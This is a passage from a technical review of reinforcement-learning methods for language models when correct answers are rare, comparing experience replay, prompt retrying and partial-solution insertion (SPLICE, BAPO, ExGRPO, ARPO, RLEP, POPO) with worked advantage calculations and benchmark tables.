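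LatentRevise needs only the final answer, which a maths verifier already has. But because it steers the output towards that answer, a correct result is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than in an ordinary rollout.

#### Inserted partial solutions

An agent's failure may come down to one bad stretch in a long rollout. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, use a stronger model to replace only that stretch. After an all-fail group, their method, SPLICE, works as follows:

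1. The stronger model reads one of the failed rollouts and picks a point where it could have gone differently.
2. It writes three alternative segments from that point, each at most 30% as long as an average rollout.
3. The model in training takes over after each segment and tries to finish the task three times.
4. The program discards segments that never led to success, and trains the model to write the others, giving more weight to those that led to success more often.

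After training with SPLICE, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.9% of the bug-fixing training tasks that it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% after GRPO. Training on complete solutions from the stronger model reached 15.9%, even though the stronger model succeeded in 55.1% of its attempts at complete solutions, compared with 30.7% under SPLICE. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark that Verma used, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 25.7% of the bugs after SPLICE and 15.9% after GRPO.

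Segments of at most 10% of a rollout lowered the SWE-bench score to 18.2%, probably because they were too short to get the model close to a solution. Segments of up to 50% gave 24.3% but needed much more work from the stronger model. Letting the stronger model finish the task and also training on its ending gave 22.3%, which suggests that long stretches of another model's text are harder to learn from.

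The 30.7% figure can be roughly compared with the chance of getting a success by sampling more. Reaching a 30.7% chance takes about 36 fresh rollouts at a success rate of 1%, and about 370 at 0.1%. SPLICE uses at most nine partial rollouts plus the three segments. At a success rate above about 4%, nine extra rollouts would do as well without a stronger model. This comparison assumes that the 30.7% would hold at every success rate, which nobody has tested. SPLICE also needs an environment that the program can restore to an earlier point.

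### Three ways to use the budget when success is rare

Once the model succeeds occasionally, the training program can generate more outputs and discard the groups with no successes, retry old prompts with the current model, or replay stored outputs.

#### Generating more and filtering

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, takes the first approach, known as dynamic sampling. It discards every group with equal rewards and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Filling a batch of $B$ groups takes $B/P(\text{mixed})$ prompts on average, using the mixed-group probability from earlier. For 128 groups of 8:

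| Success rate | Prompts needed | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1,660 | 13,300 |
| 0.1% | 16,100 | 128,000 |

Dynamic sampling makes every update full-sized, but each informative group still takes as many rollouts as before. In a dataset of varied difficulty, it also fills the batch mostly with prompts that the model already solves fairly often, as Liao and colleagues point out. Dynamic sampling therefore does little for the rarest successes.

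#### Retrying and replaying in Buffer Matters

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, combined the other two approaches and compared the result with dynamic sampling. Their method, BAPO, generates groups of 8 and builds each training batch from three parts:

- **Fresh groups.** The program keeps only mixed groups, which make up roughly 40–60% of the examples it trains on.
- **Retried prompts.** A list holds up to 256 recent prompts on which the model succeeded at most once in eight attempts. Every five steps, the current model tries up to 128 of them again. The program keeps the new group if it has at least two successes and at least one failure.
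- **Stored groups.** The program fills the remaining space with mixed groups from the last three steps. It chooses them by success rate, from a band that starts at 1/8 to 2/8 and moves up to 4/8 to 5/8 as average reward rises.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for three passes through 40,000 maths problems. Of the sampled problems that the model had initially failed in all eight attempts, 31% improved with BAPO and 19% with GRPO. Some would have improved by luck on a second measurement, but this should raise both figures about equally, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

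| Method | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks | Rollouts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% | 677,000 | 41 hours |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 54.2% | 1,921,000 | 64 hours |
| BAPO | 56.0% | 733,000 | 47 hours |

BAPO was more accurate than dynamic sampling while using 38% as many rollouts and about three-quarters of the training time. Training time fell by less than the number of rollouts because generating them is only part of the work. However, the two methods tied at 68.1% accuracy on a number puzzle with a 7-billion-parameter model.

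Wan and colleagues then removed one part of the batch at a time. They did this on the number puzzle with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on geometry problems with a 3-billion-parameter model that can read diagrams.

| Method | Number puzzle | Time | Geometry | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.4% | 3h 47m | 39.8% | 7h 55m |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 58.2% | 6h 35m | 42.7% | 12h 19m |
| BAPO | 60.3% | 3h 23m | 43.2% | 5h 50m |
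| BAPO without retried prompts | 47.8% | 2h 38m | 33.8% | 3h 42m |
| BAPO without stored groups | 51.6% | 3h 04m | 36.0% | 4h 31m |

Without the retried prompts, BAPO scored below plain GRPO on both tasks, so replaying stored groups did not make up for the missing retries of hard prompts. The main maths experiment gives similar evidence, since RePO, another method that mixes stored outputs with fresh ones, averaged 50.5%, also below GRPO. However, removing part of the batch also left fewer examples to train on, as the shorter times show, so some of the drop in score may come from less training rather than from the usefulness of the missing part.

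The exact thresholds seem to matter less. A simpler version, which retries only prompts where every attempt failed and reuses only groups with exactly four successes in eight attempts, still beat GRPO on AIME problems with an 8-billion-parameter model.

BAPO is a weaker test of replaying rare successes than its name for the hard prompts suggests. It drops stored groups after three steps, so it never replays a success long after finding it. It also discards any retried group with only one success. At a success rate of 1%, only 0.3% of retried groups have at least two successes, compared with 19% at a success rate of 10%. The retries therefore mostly pick up prompts that have become easier because of what the model learned from other prompts.

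A retry takes as much compute as any other group, so it is worth doing when the success rate $p$ has risen since the last visit. If $p$ has gone from 1% to 10%, a retry is about seven times as likely to give a mixed group. Replay needs no new generation and works even if $p$ hasn't changed, but it adds no new solutions and the stored text grows stale.

### Prioritising prompts instead of outputs

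A program can also choose which prompts to revisit and generate fresh outputs for them, which keeps training on-policy. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, gives each prompt the priority

$$\omega=p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the measured success rate. This is the average squared advantage in a group when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A fraction $p$ of the rollouts have advantage $1-p$ and the rest have $-p$, so the average square is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. It is highest at a success rate of one half and zero for prompts that the model always solves or always fails.

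Fatemi argues for prioritising prompts because the original form of prioritised replay doesn't fit language models. GRPO has no value network to supply temporal-difference errors. Even if it did, the error at a single token might reveal little about whether the whole problem is worth practising, and summing the errors over an output would be arbitrary. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the FreshPER paper, which presents a replay method for language models, disputes it.

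Prompts with $p$ at 0 or 1 would never come up again under this rule, so Fatemi moves them to separate pools and retests a few at intervals. The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 maths problems, four per step. Prioritising beat uniform sampling at almost every test during the first 250 steps. When training continued briefly past that point, performance fluctuated but improved little.

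More than 600 of the problems were still unseen at step 250. Fatemi had given unseen problems a priority of 0.2, so any problem with three to five successes out of eight went ahead of them. Fatemi suggests this as one reason for the plateau, along with a learning rate that may have been too high for the larger updates. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues favoured fresh groups with success rates near one half, the model learned faster at first but finished below a version that kept every mixed group.

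The priority $p(1-p)$ also suits rare successes poorly. A problem with one success in eight gets 0.11, which is less than half the maximum and lower than the priority of any problem not yet seen. Retesting unsolved problems is also slow. At Fatemi's rate of three retests every ten steps, a pool of 300 problems takes 1,000 steps to get through. And if GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, every mixed group has the same average squared advantage, so $p(1-p)$ no longer measures the size of the update. The chance of a mixed group would then be a better priority. With groups of 8, it gives a prompt with a 10% success rate 57% of the maximum priority, compared with 36% under $p(1-p)$.

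### A first remedy for each range

The table below is a judgement based on these studies, none of which tested the whole procedure. It assumes groups of 8 rollouts, about 160 rollouts per prompt over the run, and failures that aren't explained by truncated outputs or a faulty verifier.

| Measured success rate | First remedy to try |
|---|---|
| No success in 100 or more attempts, with easier versions of the task available | Mix in problems of every available difficulty |
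| No success in 100 or more attempts, with reference solutions available | Give hints after all-fail groups, and weaken them as the model improves |
| No success in 100 or more attempts on a long agent task, with a stronger model available | Insert short segments into failed rollouts |
| No success in 100 or more attempts, and no source of help | Set the prompts aside and retest a few regularly |
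| Up to about 3%, with at least one success found | Store every success and replay it, while still sampling the prompt |
| About 3% to 12% | Retry the prompts with the current model, and add replay if generation takes most of the time |
| About 12% to 90% | Train normally, and filter out groups with equal rewards |
| Above 90% | Sample the prompts occasionally to check for forgetting |

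## Choosing which outputs to store and replay first

Anyone who stores and replays every success must still decide whether to keep failures too, whether to keep each rollout with its group, which entries to draw first, and when to delete entries. The most detailed tests of these choices on language models are by Yoo and colleagues and by Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ExGRPO*. The two groups chose differently on almost every point, and they disagree most about whether to favour rare successes on hard prompts or successes on prompts of medium difficulty.

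### Successes only, or failures too

The main reason to store rare successes is that they take many rollouts to replace. At a success rate of 1%, a new success takes 100 rollouts on average, while a new failure takes about one. New failures also show the current model's mistakes, while an old failure may show a mistake the model no longer makes. ExGRPO therefore stores only successes.

If the model fails an easy prompt only 1% of the time, failures are the rare outputs and another success adds little. Yoo and colleagues' buffer stores both successes and failures, but only from groups that contain both, so it never stores rollouts from a group in which every attempt failed. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which studies a model that reasons about video, gives wrong answers higher priority than right ones. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, that rule would mostly replay failures, which the model already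 produces in large numbers.

Zhan and colleagues concede that ExGRPO may neglect useful failures. Nobody has settled how useful those failures are, because Yoo and colleagues didn't test rare successes and rare failures separately. But when a run has stalled on hard prompts, failures are easier to leave out than successes.

### Whole groups or single rollouts

Storing a whole group of rollouts preserves the comparison used to compute their advantages, so the advantages still sum to zero. But if only one rollout in eight succeeded, seven of every eight replayed rollouts are failures. Storing rollouts individually lets the program replay the success without the failures, but the success keeps the advantage it had when it was generated, because updating it would require sampling a new group from the current model.

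ExGRPO stores successes individually and builds a new group around each one it replays. The current model writes seven new rollouts for the same question, and the program computes advantages across all eight. The stored success gets a large advantage while the model still fails the question, and none once all seven new rollouts succeed. Replaying it turns what would have been an all-fail group into a mixed one, but the model still has to generate the other seven rollouts.

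*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced FreshPER, which stores each complete agent episode, including the environment's responses, as a single entry.

Memory is rarely the deciding factor. ExGRPO's largest buffer held 202,011 rollouts in 1.77 GB. Yoo and colleagues' rollouts took far more space, about half a megabyte each, but their buffer never needed more than about 6 GB.

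### Priority by advantage: a worked example

Yoo and colleagues use the size of a rollout's advantage as its priority, in place of the prediction error from the original prioritised replay. If $k$ rollouts in a group of $G$ succeed, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}}=+\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With one success in a group of eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The program draws each rollout in proportion to $|A|^{\alpha}$, so the success's share of the draws from its group is

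$$\frac{2.65^{\alpha}}{2.65^{\alpha}+7\times 0.38^{\alpha}}$$

This is 12.5% at α = 0 (a uniform draw), about 27% at α = 0.5, and 50% at α = 1. The 50% holds for every mixed group because the advantages sum to zero, so the positive and negative advantages have equal total size.

When drawn, the success also has an advantage seven times the size of a failure's. Under a uniform draw, the total push towards the success equals the total push away from the failures. At α = 0.5 the push towards the success is 2.65 times as large, and at α = 1 it is seven times as large, so replay mostly teaches the model what worked.

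The updates also get bigger, because the average size of a drawn advantage for this group rises from 0.66 under a uniform draw to 1.0 at α = 0.5 and 1.5 at α = 1. Fatemi observed that larger updates of this kind made training unstable with off-the-shelf settings.

If seven rollouts succeed and one fails, the signs of the advantages swap. The lone failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and the same 27% of the draws at α = 0.5, so replay mostly pushes the model away from one unusual mistake. The size of an advantage therefore doesn't show whether an output is a rare success on a hard prompt or a rare failure on an easy one.

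The balance between rare successes and rare failures depends on the model. Yoo and colleagues sampled eight rollouts on each of 5,000 training prompts before training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, 19.0% of prompts had exactly one success and 0.2% had exactly seven, so 99% of the top-priority rollouts were rare successes. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share was 86%. This share should fall as training raises success rates. A run that needs only the rare successes can give failures a priority of zero.

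Advantage priority also favours hard prompts less than it might seem:

| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Successes' share of the group's draws at α = 0.5 | Draws for the whole group, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 27% | 0.74 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 37% | 0.90 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 63% | 0.90 |
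| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 73% | 0.74 |

In a group of eight, a lone success gets 1.6 times as many draws as a success from an evenly split group, but the seven failures get so few that the group as a whole gets 26% fewer draws than the evenly split one. Removing the division by the standard deviation leaves the shares within each group unchanged but reduces the lone success's advantage from 1.6 times to 1.3.

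When a program ranks whole prompts instead of rollouts, its ranking can depend on how it combines the advantages in each group. With pass-or-fail rewards, the average size of the advantages is greatest when half the rollouts succeed, while the largest single advantage is greatest when only one rollout differs from the rest. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PSPO*, describe both options, but their main tests used the advantage of the last rollout generated. If one rollout in eight succeeds, that advantage is large when the success happens to come last, which is one time in eight, and small otherwise, whatever the prompt's real value. Adding this priority to GRPO raised average accuracy for two of their five models and lowered it for the other three.

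### The rollout-level study

At each step, Yoo and colleagues' program does the following:

1. The model generates eight rollouts for each of 256 prompts, and the program drops the groups with equal rewards.
2. The program draws half as many rollouts from the buffer as remain in the fresh batch, with α = 0.5. The replay share is therefore one third.
3. It trains on all the remaining fresh rollouts together with the old ones, using each old rollout's original advantage and a clipped importance ratio.
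4. It adds the fresh rollouts to the buffer and deletes any that are more than ten steps old.

Replay starts after 20 steps. The program omits the weight that Schaul and colleagues used to correct for uneven draws. At full strength, that weight would make the average update the same as with a uniform draw, which would cancel the effect of favouring rare outputs.

Yoo and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 40,306 maths problems for 200 steps, with three runs per version. The table shows average scores across five benchmarks and the standard deviation between runs. Pass@k uses 8 attempts per problem on one benchmark and 16 on the others.

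| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with replay | Gain in points | Pass@k, GRPO | Pass@k, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.18% ± 0.19 | 11.79% ± 0.25 | 0.61 | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| 1.7B | 15.86% ± 0.10 | 16.46% ± 0.18 | 0.60 | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| 4B | 27.77% ± 0.98 | 29.43% ± 2.25 | 1.66 | 42.0% | 48.9% |

The largest gain in accuracy, for the 4B model, is the least certain because its runs varied by more than the gain. The two smaller gains are more certain because they are larger relative to the variation between runs. Pass@k for the 4B model rose by 6.9 points, about what one would hope for from a method that replays rare solutions.

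#### Which part of the design helped

The tests of single design choices used one run per version, mostly with the 1.7B model. For the priority, they gave:

| Priority | What the buffer stores | Accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | nothing | 15.75% | 27.64% |
| Uniform | whole groups | 15.94% | 27.48% |
| Uniform | single rollouts | 16.19% | 28.96% |
| Spread of rewards in the group | whole groups | 15.43% | 29.04% |
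| Spread of rewards in the group | single rollouts | 16.04% | 29.16% |
| Size of the advantage | single rollouts | 16.58% | 32.35% |

Replaying single rollouts worked better than replaying whole groups under both priorities that allowed the comparison, and prioritizing by advantage worked better than the other two priorities. The most useful control is drawing single rollouts uniformly, because it replays the same number of rollouts from the same kind of buffer. Prioritizing by advantage beat this control by 0.39 points in accuracy and 3.39 points in pass@k.

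These margins are small for single runs. Across three runs, the winning version's pass@k averaged 30.3% instead of 32.35%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A sweep over α looks similarly noisy. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy from 16.58% to 15.96% when the program drew half as many old rollouts as fresh ones, but raised it from 15.99% to 16.53% when it drew equal numbers of each. It's hard to see why stronger priority would hurt in one case and help in the other.

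The method of combining old and fresh rollouts mattered more. Classic replay puts old and fresh rollouts in one pool and draws the whole batch from it. At 4B, pooling lowered accuracy to 23.54%, compared with 26.71% without replay. In that run, the buffer holds roughly 10,000 rollouts and each step adds about 1,000 fresh ones. If the draw treated old and fresh rollouts alike, about nine-tenths of the batch would be old, and the program would skip most of the fresh rollouts at that step. Two simpler replay methods that also drew from one pool scored below GRPO at 4B, averaged over three runs. At 0.6B, pooling lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points compared with keeping every fresh rollout in the batch.

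Stored rollouts stopped helping soon after they were generated. Accuracy was 16.49% with an age limit of 1 step, 16.58% with 10, 16.01% with 30 and 15.28% with 60. Pass@k at the same limits was 29.59%, 32.35%, 27.34% and 26.66%. The 60-step limit was worse than no replay on both measures.

This method keeps each success for only ten steps, so it can't keep replaying one throughout the long wait for the next. With 256 prompts per step, each prompt comes up about every 157 steps, and the program deletes a success long before its prompt returns. An entry is drawn only 0.5 times on average during its ten steps in the buffer. A lone success would be drawn about 0.9 times, given the mix of groups that the 4B model produced before training. The method therefore roughly doubles the use of a rare success, from one update to two, and the results provide little evidence about replaying it dozens of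 times.

#### Compute, larger models and untested cases

Replay adds rollouts to every update, so Yoo and colleagues also compared the 4B runs after training on equal numbers of tokens. On four contest benchmarks with four attempts per problem, replay scored 0.75 points higher than GRPO in accuracy and 2.50 points higher in pass@k, although it had seen only 86% as many training prompts. Each step took 24% longer with replay, but it reached GRPO's final accuracy at step 151 instead of 200, which saves about 6% of the training time at those average speeds.

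A single run at 8B showed almost no gain, with 29.97% accuracy against 29.84%. It used half the usual batch size, so the difference from the results at other model sizes may not be due to model size alone. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the stronger model was already past the range where the priority helps most. At the start, 22.1% of its groups had at least four successes and at least one failure, compared with 9.8% at 4B, while the share with one to three successes was about the same.

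The study covers maths with pass-or-fail rewards and stops at 200 steps. It doesn't include agents, or a comparison with using the extra compute for dynamic sampling. The advantage formulas also don't hold with partial credit, where a large advantage may not come from a rare success.

### ExGRPO: medium difficulty and low entropy

Zhan and colleagues chose their priorities after studying ordinary training without replay. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model three times, each time using only questions from one range of success rates:

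| Questions used | Success rate | Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | above 0 and up to 25% | 41.6% |
| Medium | above 25% and up to 75% | 42.3% |
| Easy | above 75% and below 100% | 41.1% |
| All | any | 45.3% |

Medium questions gave the best results of any single difficulty range, but they beat hard ones by only 0.7 points, and their batches contained about 15% more questions. Using all the questions beat every single range by at least 3 points, so the results support variety more strongly than medium difficulty.

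The other finding was that, among correct answers, reasoning that a larger model judged sound had lower entropy on average. A success that the model being trained wrote with little uncertainty is therefore less likely to be a lucky guess, and repeating lucky guesses can entrench bad reasoning.

ExGRPO turns these findings into a procedure:

1. Training begins without replay, and replay switches on once 35% of the rollouts in a batch succeed. This delayed start keeps poor early solutions from dominating the buffer.
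2. The program stores every success from a question that the model solves only some of the time.
3. It sorts the stored questions into buckets by their latest success rate and chooses buckets using a bell curve centred on 50%.
4. For each question it draws, it picks the stored success with the lowest entropy under the current model.
5. It combines that success with seven new rollouts, as described above. In each batch, half the questions come from the buffer and half are fresh.
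6. When every rollout for a question succeeds, the question moves to a retired set.

#### Results

ExGRPO raised average maths accuracy on all five models:

| Model | Ordinary training | ExGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 30.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.3% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.9% | 23.0% |

A consistent gain across five models is better evidence than any single result. Training steps took 19% longer on the 7B maths model and 2% longer on the 1.5B one.

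The run on the Llama 3.1 8B base model comes closest to the stall described earlier. The model could solve so few problems that rewards stayed low, and without replay its entropy eventually exploded and training collapsed. With replay, the model kept training on its early lucky successes, and training stayed stable. Zhan and colleagues had to drop the delayed start for this model because it would never have reached the threshold. A delayed start is therefore the wrong choice when successes are rare from the beginning.

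After training with replay, the model was still poor at maths, with accuracy rising from 3.7% to 6.1%. Its average on three benchmarks outside maths rose from 1.3% to 30.8%, but much of that gain probably came from better formatting. Before training, the model scored 0.2% on a multiple-choice science test, far below chance, so it hardly ever produced an answer that the checker could read.

The share of questions drawn from the buffer also affected accuracy on the 7B maths model. Accuracy was 45.3% with no replay, 46.4% when a quarter of the questions came from the buffer, 48.4% at half, and 44.8% at three quarters. Only one in eight rollouts for each replayed question came from the buffer, so stored text made up about 6% of all rollouts at half and about 9% at three quarters. The drop at three quarters may therefore be due less to stale text than to having new questions in only a quarter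 of each batch.

Removing parts of the selection also lowered accuracy, to 46.7% when the program chose questions at random, 46.3% when it chose at random among a question's successes, and 46.0% when it chose the success with the highest entropy. Removing policy shaping, which reweights the stored tokens, lowered accuracy the most, to 41.2%, so how the update treats a stored success seems to matter more than which success the program picks.

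### When to retire an entry

A stored output stops being useful when it is too old or when the model has mastered its prompt. Yoo and colleagues delete outputs by age alone. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* lowers each episode's priority as it ages and deletes the lowest-priority episode when the buffer is full, so it can keep an old but valuable episode and delete a newer, less valuable one.

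ExGRPO retires a question once the model has mastered it. This suits its update, because a stored success grouped with seven new successes has an advantage of zero. Bringing back 10% of the retired questions every 25 steps lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 45.3%. Fatemi's method occasionally retests solved prompts and trains on one again only if the model has started to fail it, which is a gentler way to guard against forgetting.

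One perfect group is weak evidence of mastery, however. A model with a 90% success rate on a problem succeeds in all eight attempts 43% of the time. Requiring two perfect groups in a row lowers that chance to 19%.

Difficulty labels go out of date too. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) followed 1,495 grade-school maths problems through training, with 32 rollouts per problem at each check. Of the problems that began with a success rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 21% were in that range at the end. A priority based on success rate therefore needs regular updates, and ExGRPO updates it from each new group of rollouts. *Video-FLAIR* replaces a prompt's stored entry only when the new priority is higher, so a prompt that was once hard keeps its high priority after the model has learned it.

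For rare successes, it seems safest to keep a few different solutions per prompt until the model solves it reliably, and to delete solutions first from prompts that have many. How long a solution can stay in the buffer depends on how it is used in training. Yoo and colleagues found that sixty steps was too long when they filled a third of each batch with old rollouts and never updated those rollouts' advantages. ExGRPO had no age limit, but it used far fewer stored rollouts and compared each one with new rollouts.

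### Rare successes or medium difficulty?

Yoo and colleagues argue that replay should favour rollouts that are rare in ordinary batches. Early in training, these are mostly lone successes on hard prompts. Zhan and colleagues argue for favouring medium difficulty instead. When they moved the centre of the bell curve they use for selection from a 50% success rate to 25%, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.3%.

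The two systems differ in much more than this preference:

| | Yoo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rollouts | successes and failures | successes only |
| Draws that go to a lone success when its group or question comes up | 27% | 100% |
| Stored share of all rollouts trained on | about 33% | about 6% |
| Age limit | 10 steps | none |
| Advantage of a stored rollout | fixed when generated | recomputed with seven new rollouts |
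| Model in the main test of priorities | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |

ExGRPO favors questions of medium difficulty, but when it selects a question with only one stored success, it always replays that success because the buffer holds no others for that question.

The test of the hard-biased draw is also weaker than its 2.1-point gap suggests. The published bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, but success rates run only from 0 to 1, so the curve is almost flat over that range. With seven non-empty buckets, one for each count from 1 to 7 successes in eight attempts, the three hardest get 42.6% of the draws under the standard rule and 45.3% under the hard-biased one. It would be surprising if such a small shift lowered the score by 2 points.

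Two other results suggest that the 2.1-point gap is due to chance. First, widening the curve to a standard deviation of 1.5 changes no bucket's share by more than about 0.3 percentage points, yet accuracy fell to 46.2%. Second, 1.5 of the 2.1 points come from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other five benchmarks, the hard-biased draw did worse on three and better on two. Zhan and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between runs, so the comparison gives little reason to avoid hard prompts.

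In practice, the standard rule draws almost equally from every bucket. Sampling questions at random would instead draw most often from the buckets with the most questions, and Zhan and colleagues found that it repeatedly exposed the model to easy ones. Compared with random sampling, their rule probably shifted replay towards harder questions.

#### Evidence from fresh prompts

There are better-controlled experiments on choosing which prompts to attempt afresh. Singh and colleagues predicted the success rate of each of 24 candidate prompts at every step and trained mainly on those with predicted rates closest to a target. Lowering the target from 50% to 25% reduced accuracy by 2.8 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 1.0 point on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 24 runs each and equal numbers of generated tokens.

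Li and colleagues also found that accuracy improved with harder problems only up to a point. Training reached 64.5% accuracy when it stayed on problems with 3 to 5 successes in eight attempts, and 65.9% when it moved on to problems with 2 to 4. Continuing to problems with 1 to 3 successes lowered accuracy to 64.1%. The pattern held in all three runs, but the hardest problems always came last, so the effect of difficulty cannot be separated from that of training time.

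Other findings are harder to compare because the papers define "hard" differently. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training on hard problems gave average accuracy 1.1 to 11.2 points lower than training on the full set, across three models. The paper attributes the weak signal to problems the model never solves, and describes those it occasionally solves as useful. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) defined hard problems as those with a success rate below 25%, and found that problems with low success rates contributed most of the gain from GRPO. According to *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), easier problems help more early in training and harder ones help more after performance levels off.

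Like Fatemi's priority, *Prompt replay* (2026) and *Learning from Failures* (2026) favour prompts with moderate success rates, which seldom give empty groups. But once a success is in the buffer, the program can reuse it without having to sample another. Replay would therefore remove the reason to avoid hard prompts if empty groups were their only problem.

They may not be the only problem. Singh and colleagues found that choosing prompts with success rates near 50% increased the number of mixed groups in every setting they tested at their standard learning rate, but improved accuracy in only some. Those were mostly settings where the model failed more often than it succeeded, so the selection moved training towards easier prompts. Training on solutions at the edge of the model's ability may improve it less on other problems, in which case prompts of medium difficulty would be better for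 replay too.

#### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would store only successes and vary only which ones the program replays. One version would draw successes from groups with one success in eight, another would draw from groups with three to five, and a third version would draw equally from all mixed groups. The number of replays, the age of the entries and the fresh prompts should match across versions. Every stored success should also get the same advantage. Otherwise a lone success would get an advantage 2.65 times as large as a success from an evenly split group, and the test could not separate the effect of replaying an entry more often from the effect of reinforcing it more strongly.

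The results should separate problems by their difficulty before training, since a way of sampling that helps on hard problems could hurt on the rest. If replaying the lone successes gave the best results on hard problems without doing worse on the others, that would support replaying rare successes first. If replaying the medium group worked better even on hard problems, the limit would be what the model can learn from rare successes, which no buffer would change.

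The test would need many runs. If pass@k has a standard deviation of about 2 points, as in the 1.7B runs above, 24 runs per version would be enough to estimate the difference between two versions to within about 1.2 points. Yoo and colleagues report 28 GPU-hours per run, so the three versions would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2,500 for their entire study.

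## Adding stored successes to the policy update

After choosing a stored success, the program must use it to update the weights. In the tests of ExGRPO, this update mattered more than the choice of success.

### Splicing a success into a failed group

A stored success needs an advantage, and the simplest way to give it one is to replace one rollout in a group of eight fresh failures with it. The advantages are then the same as in any group with one success in eight. If they are computed by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, they are +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each of the seven failures.

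In the one-parameter model, where θ sets the success rate, a spliced group pushes θ by 0.875 in total. At a success rate of 0.1%, an ordinary group of eight pushes it by 0.007 on average, because only about one such group in 125 contains a success. Splicing makes the average push 125 times as large.

In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. Attempts are slow because each one runs in a virtual machine with real applications. The training program keeps a fixed-size buffer of past successes for each task and drops the oldest entries first. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the program replaces one of them with a random success from that task's buffer.

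| Success rate on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Tars-1.5, 7B | 23.5% | 26.0% | 29.9% |
| UI-Tars-DPO, 7B | 15.6% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

With the splice, the first model solved about 14 more tasks and the second about 8 more. However, the 128 training tasks came from the same 369, and Lu and colleagues found that training barely helped on tasks outside the training set. They had also chosen the 128 because the starting agent could solve each at least once in 16 attempts. Each task came up 15 times in about 60 steps, so the buffer soon held successes to replay, and they were never very old.

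In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) add stored successes to every group, not just groups where every rollout fails. They first train a model in the ordinary way, have it attempt each question 64 times, and keep the correct answers. Then they restart from the original model, add two of these answers to every 16 fresh rollouts, and compute the advantages over all 18. Each stored success gets an advantage of +2.83 if all the fresh rollouts fail, and zero if they all succeed.

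The second run matched the first run's best AIME 2024 score of 38.2% at step 135, while the first run needed 380 steps to reach it. The second run's own best was 39.9%. The best score on AIME 2025 rose from 19.8% to 22.3%, and accuracy on AMC, another maths competition, rose from 77.0% to 82.2%. But the speed-up does not count the first run's 400 steps, so it is useful mainly to someone who has already done that run. RLEP also requires at least two correct answers per question, which excludes most questions that the trained model still solves only once in hundreds of attempts.

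### Swapping the whole group

The splice only works if the same prompt comes back after a success. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, point out that this seldom happens in a large dataset. Their method, POPO, instead replaces every fresh group whose rewards are all equal with a whole group from its buffer. It uses the most recent mixed groups, which usually belong to other prompts.

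| Method | Maths, 1.5B model | Number puzzle, 3B model | Geometry, 3B model | Rollouts for the number puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.8% | 51.6% | 44.9% | 205,000 |
| GRPO with the splice | 53.3% | 52.3% | 45.7% | 205,000 |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 55.1% | 61.5% | 50.6% | 877,000 |
| POPO | 55.1% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 205,000 |

On the number puzzle, POPO nearly matched dynamic sampling with less than a quarter of the rollouts. The splice performed about as well as GRPO. On the maths set of 40,000 problems, the buffer rarely held a success for the current prompt. On the geometry set of 3,000 problems, the splice produced many more mixed groups, but accuracy rose by less than a point.

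Mao and colleagues suspect that the spliced groups have inaccurate advantages. An ordinary group's average estimates the current model's success rate, but a group of eight with one spliced-in success and seven failures averages 1/8, even if the true rate is one in a million. Swapping whole groups avoids this because all the rollouts in a group come from the same version of the model.

Stored groups look more useful in these results than in those of Wan and colleagues, whose method performed worse than GRPO on a similar puzzle when it relied on stored groups without retrying hard prompts. One likely reason is that POPO always refills the batch, while Wan and colleagues' reduced version trained on fewer examples. But POPO does little for the rarest successes, because it replaces a hard prompt that fails with something else, and a success on that prompt soon leaves the buffer.

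### Two corrections that are easy to confuse

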